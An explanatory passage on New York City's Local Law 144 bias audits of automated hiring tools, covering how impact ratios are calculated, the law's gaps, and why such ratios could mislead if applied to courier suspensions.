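Few laws require audits this detailed. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

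The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

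The law does not cover discipline, dismissal, scheduling or deactivation, so it would not help the courier. Its audits leave out age and disability, and disability matters here because so many excuses involve illness. The audits also do not test whether decisions are accurate, whether similar people get the same answer, or whether anyone can appeal. The city's rules limit the law to tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor, or uses to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore decide for itself that the law does not apply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published audits for only 18 of 391 employers and could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law.

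Extending the same calculation to suspensions would not be enough. Suppose a platform suspends 10% of couriers who are native speakers and 20% of those who are not. If the auditor compares the shares of couriers who keep their accounts, the ratio is 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89, which looks close to equal, even though couriers in the second group are twice as likely to be suspended. Nor could the auditor tell from the doubled rate whether the supervisor had treated them unfairly or they had been late more often. Testing paired cases could separate the two explanations. The EU's platform work directive does cover suspensions, and it requires platforms to evaluate their systems with workers' representatives at least every two years. The representatives could ask for paired tests and choose some of the cases.
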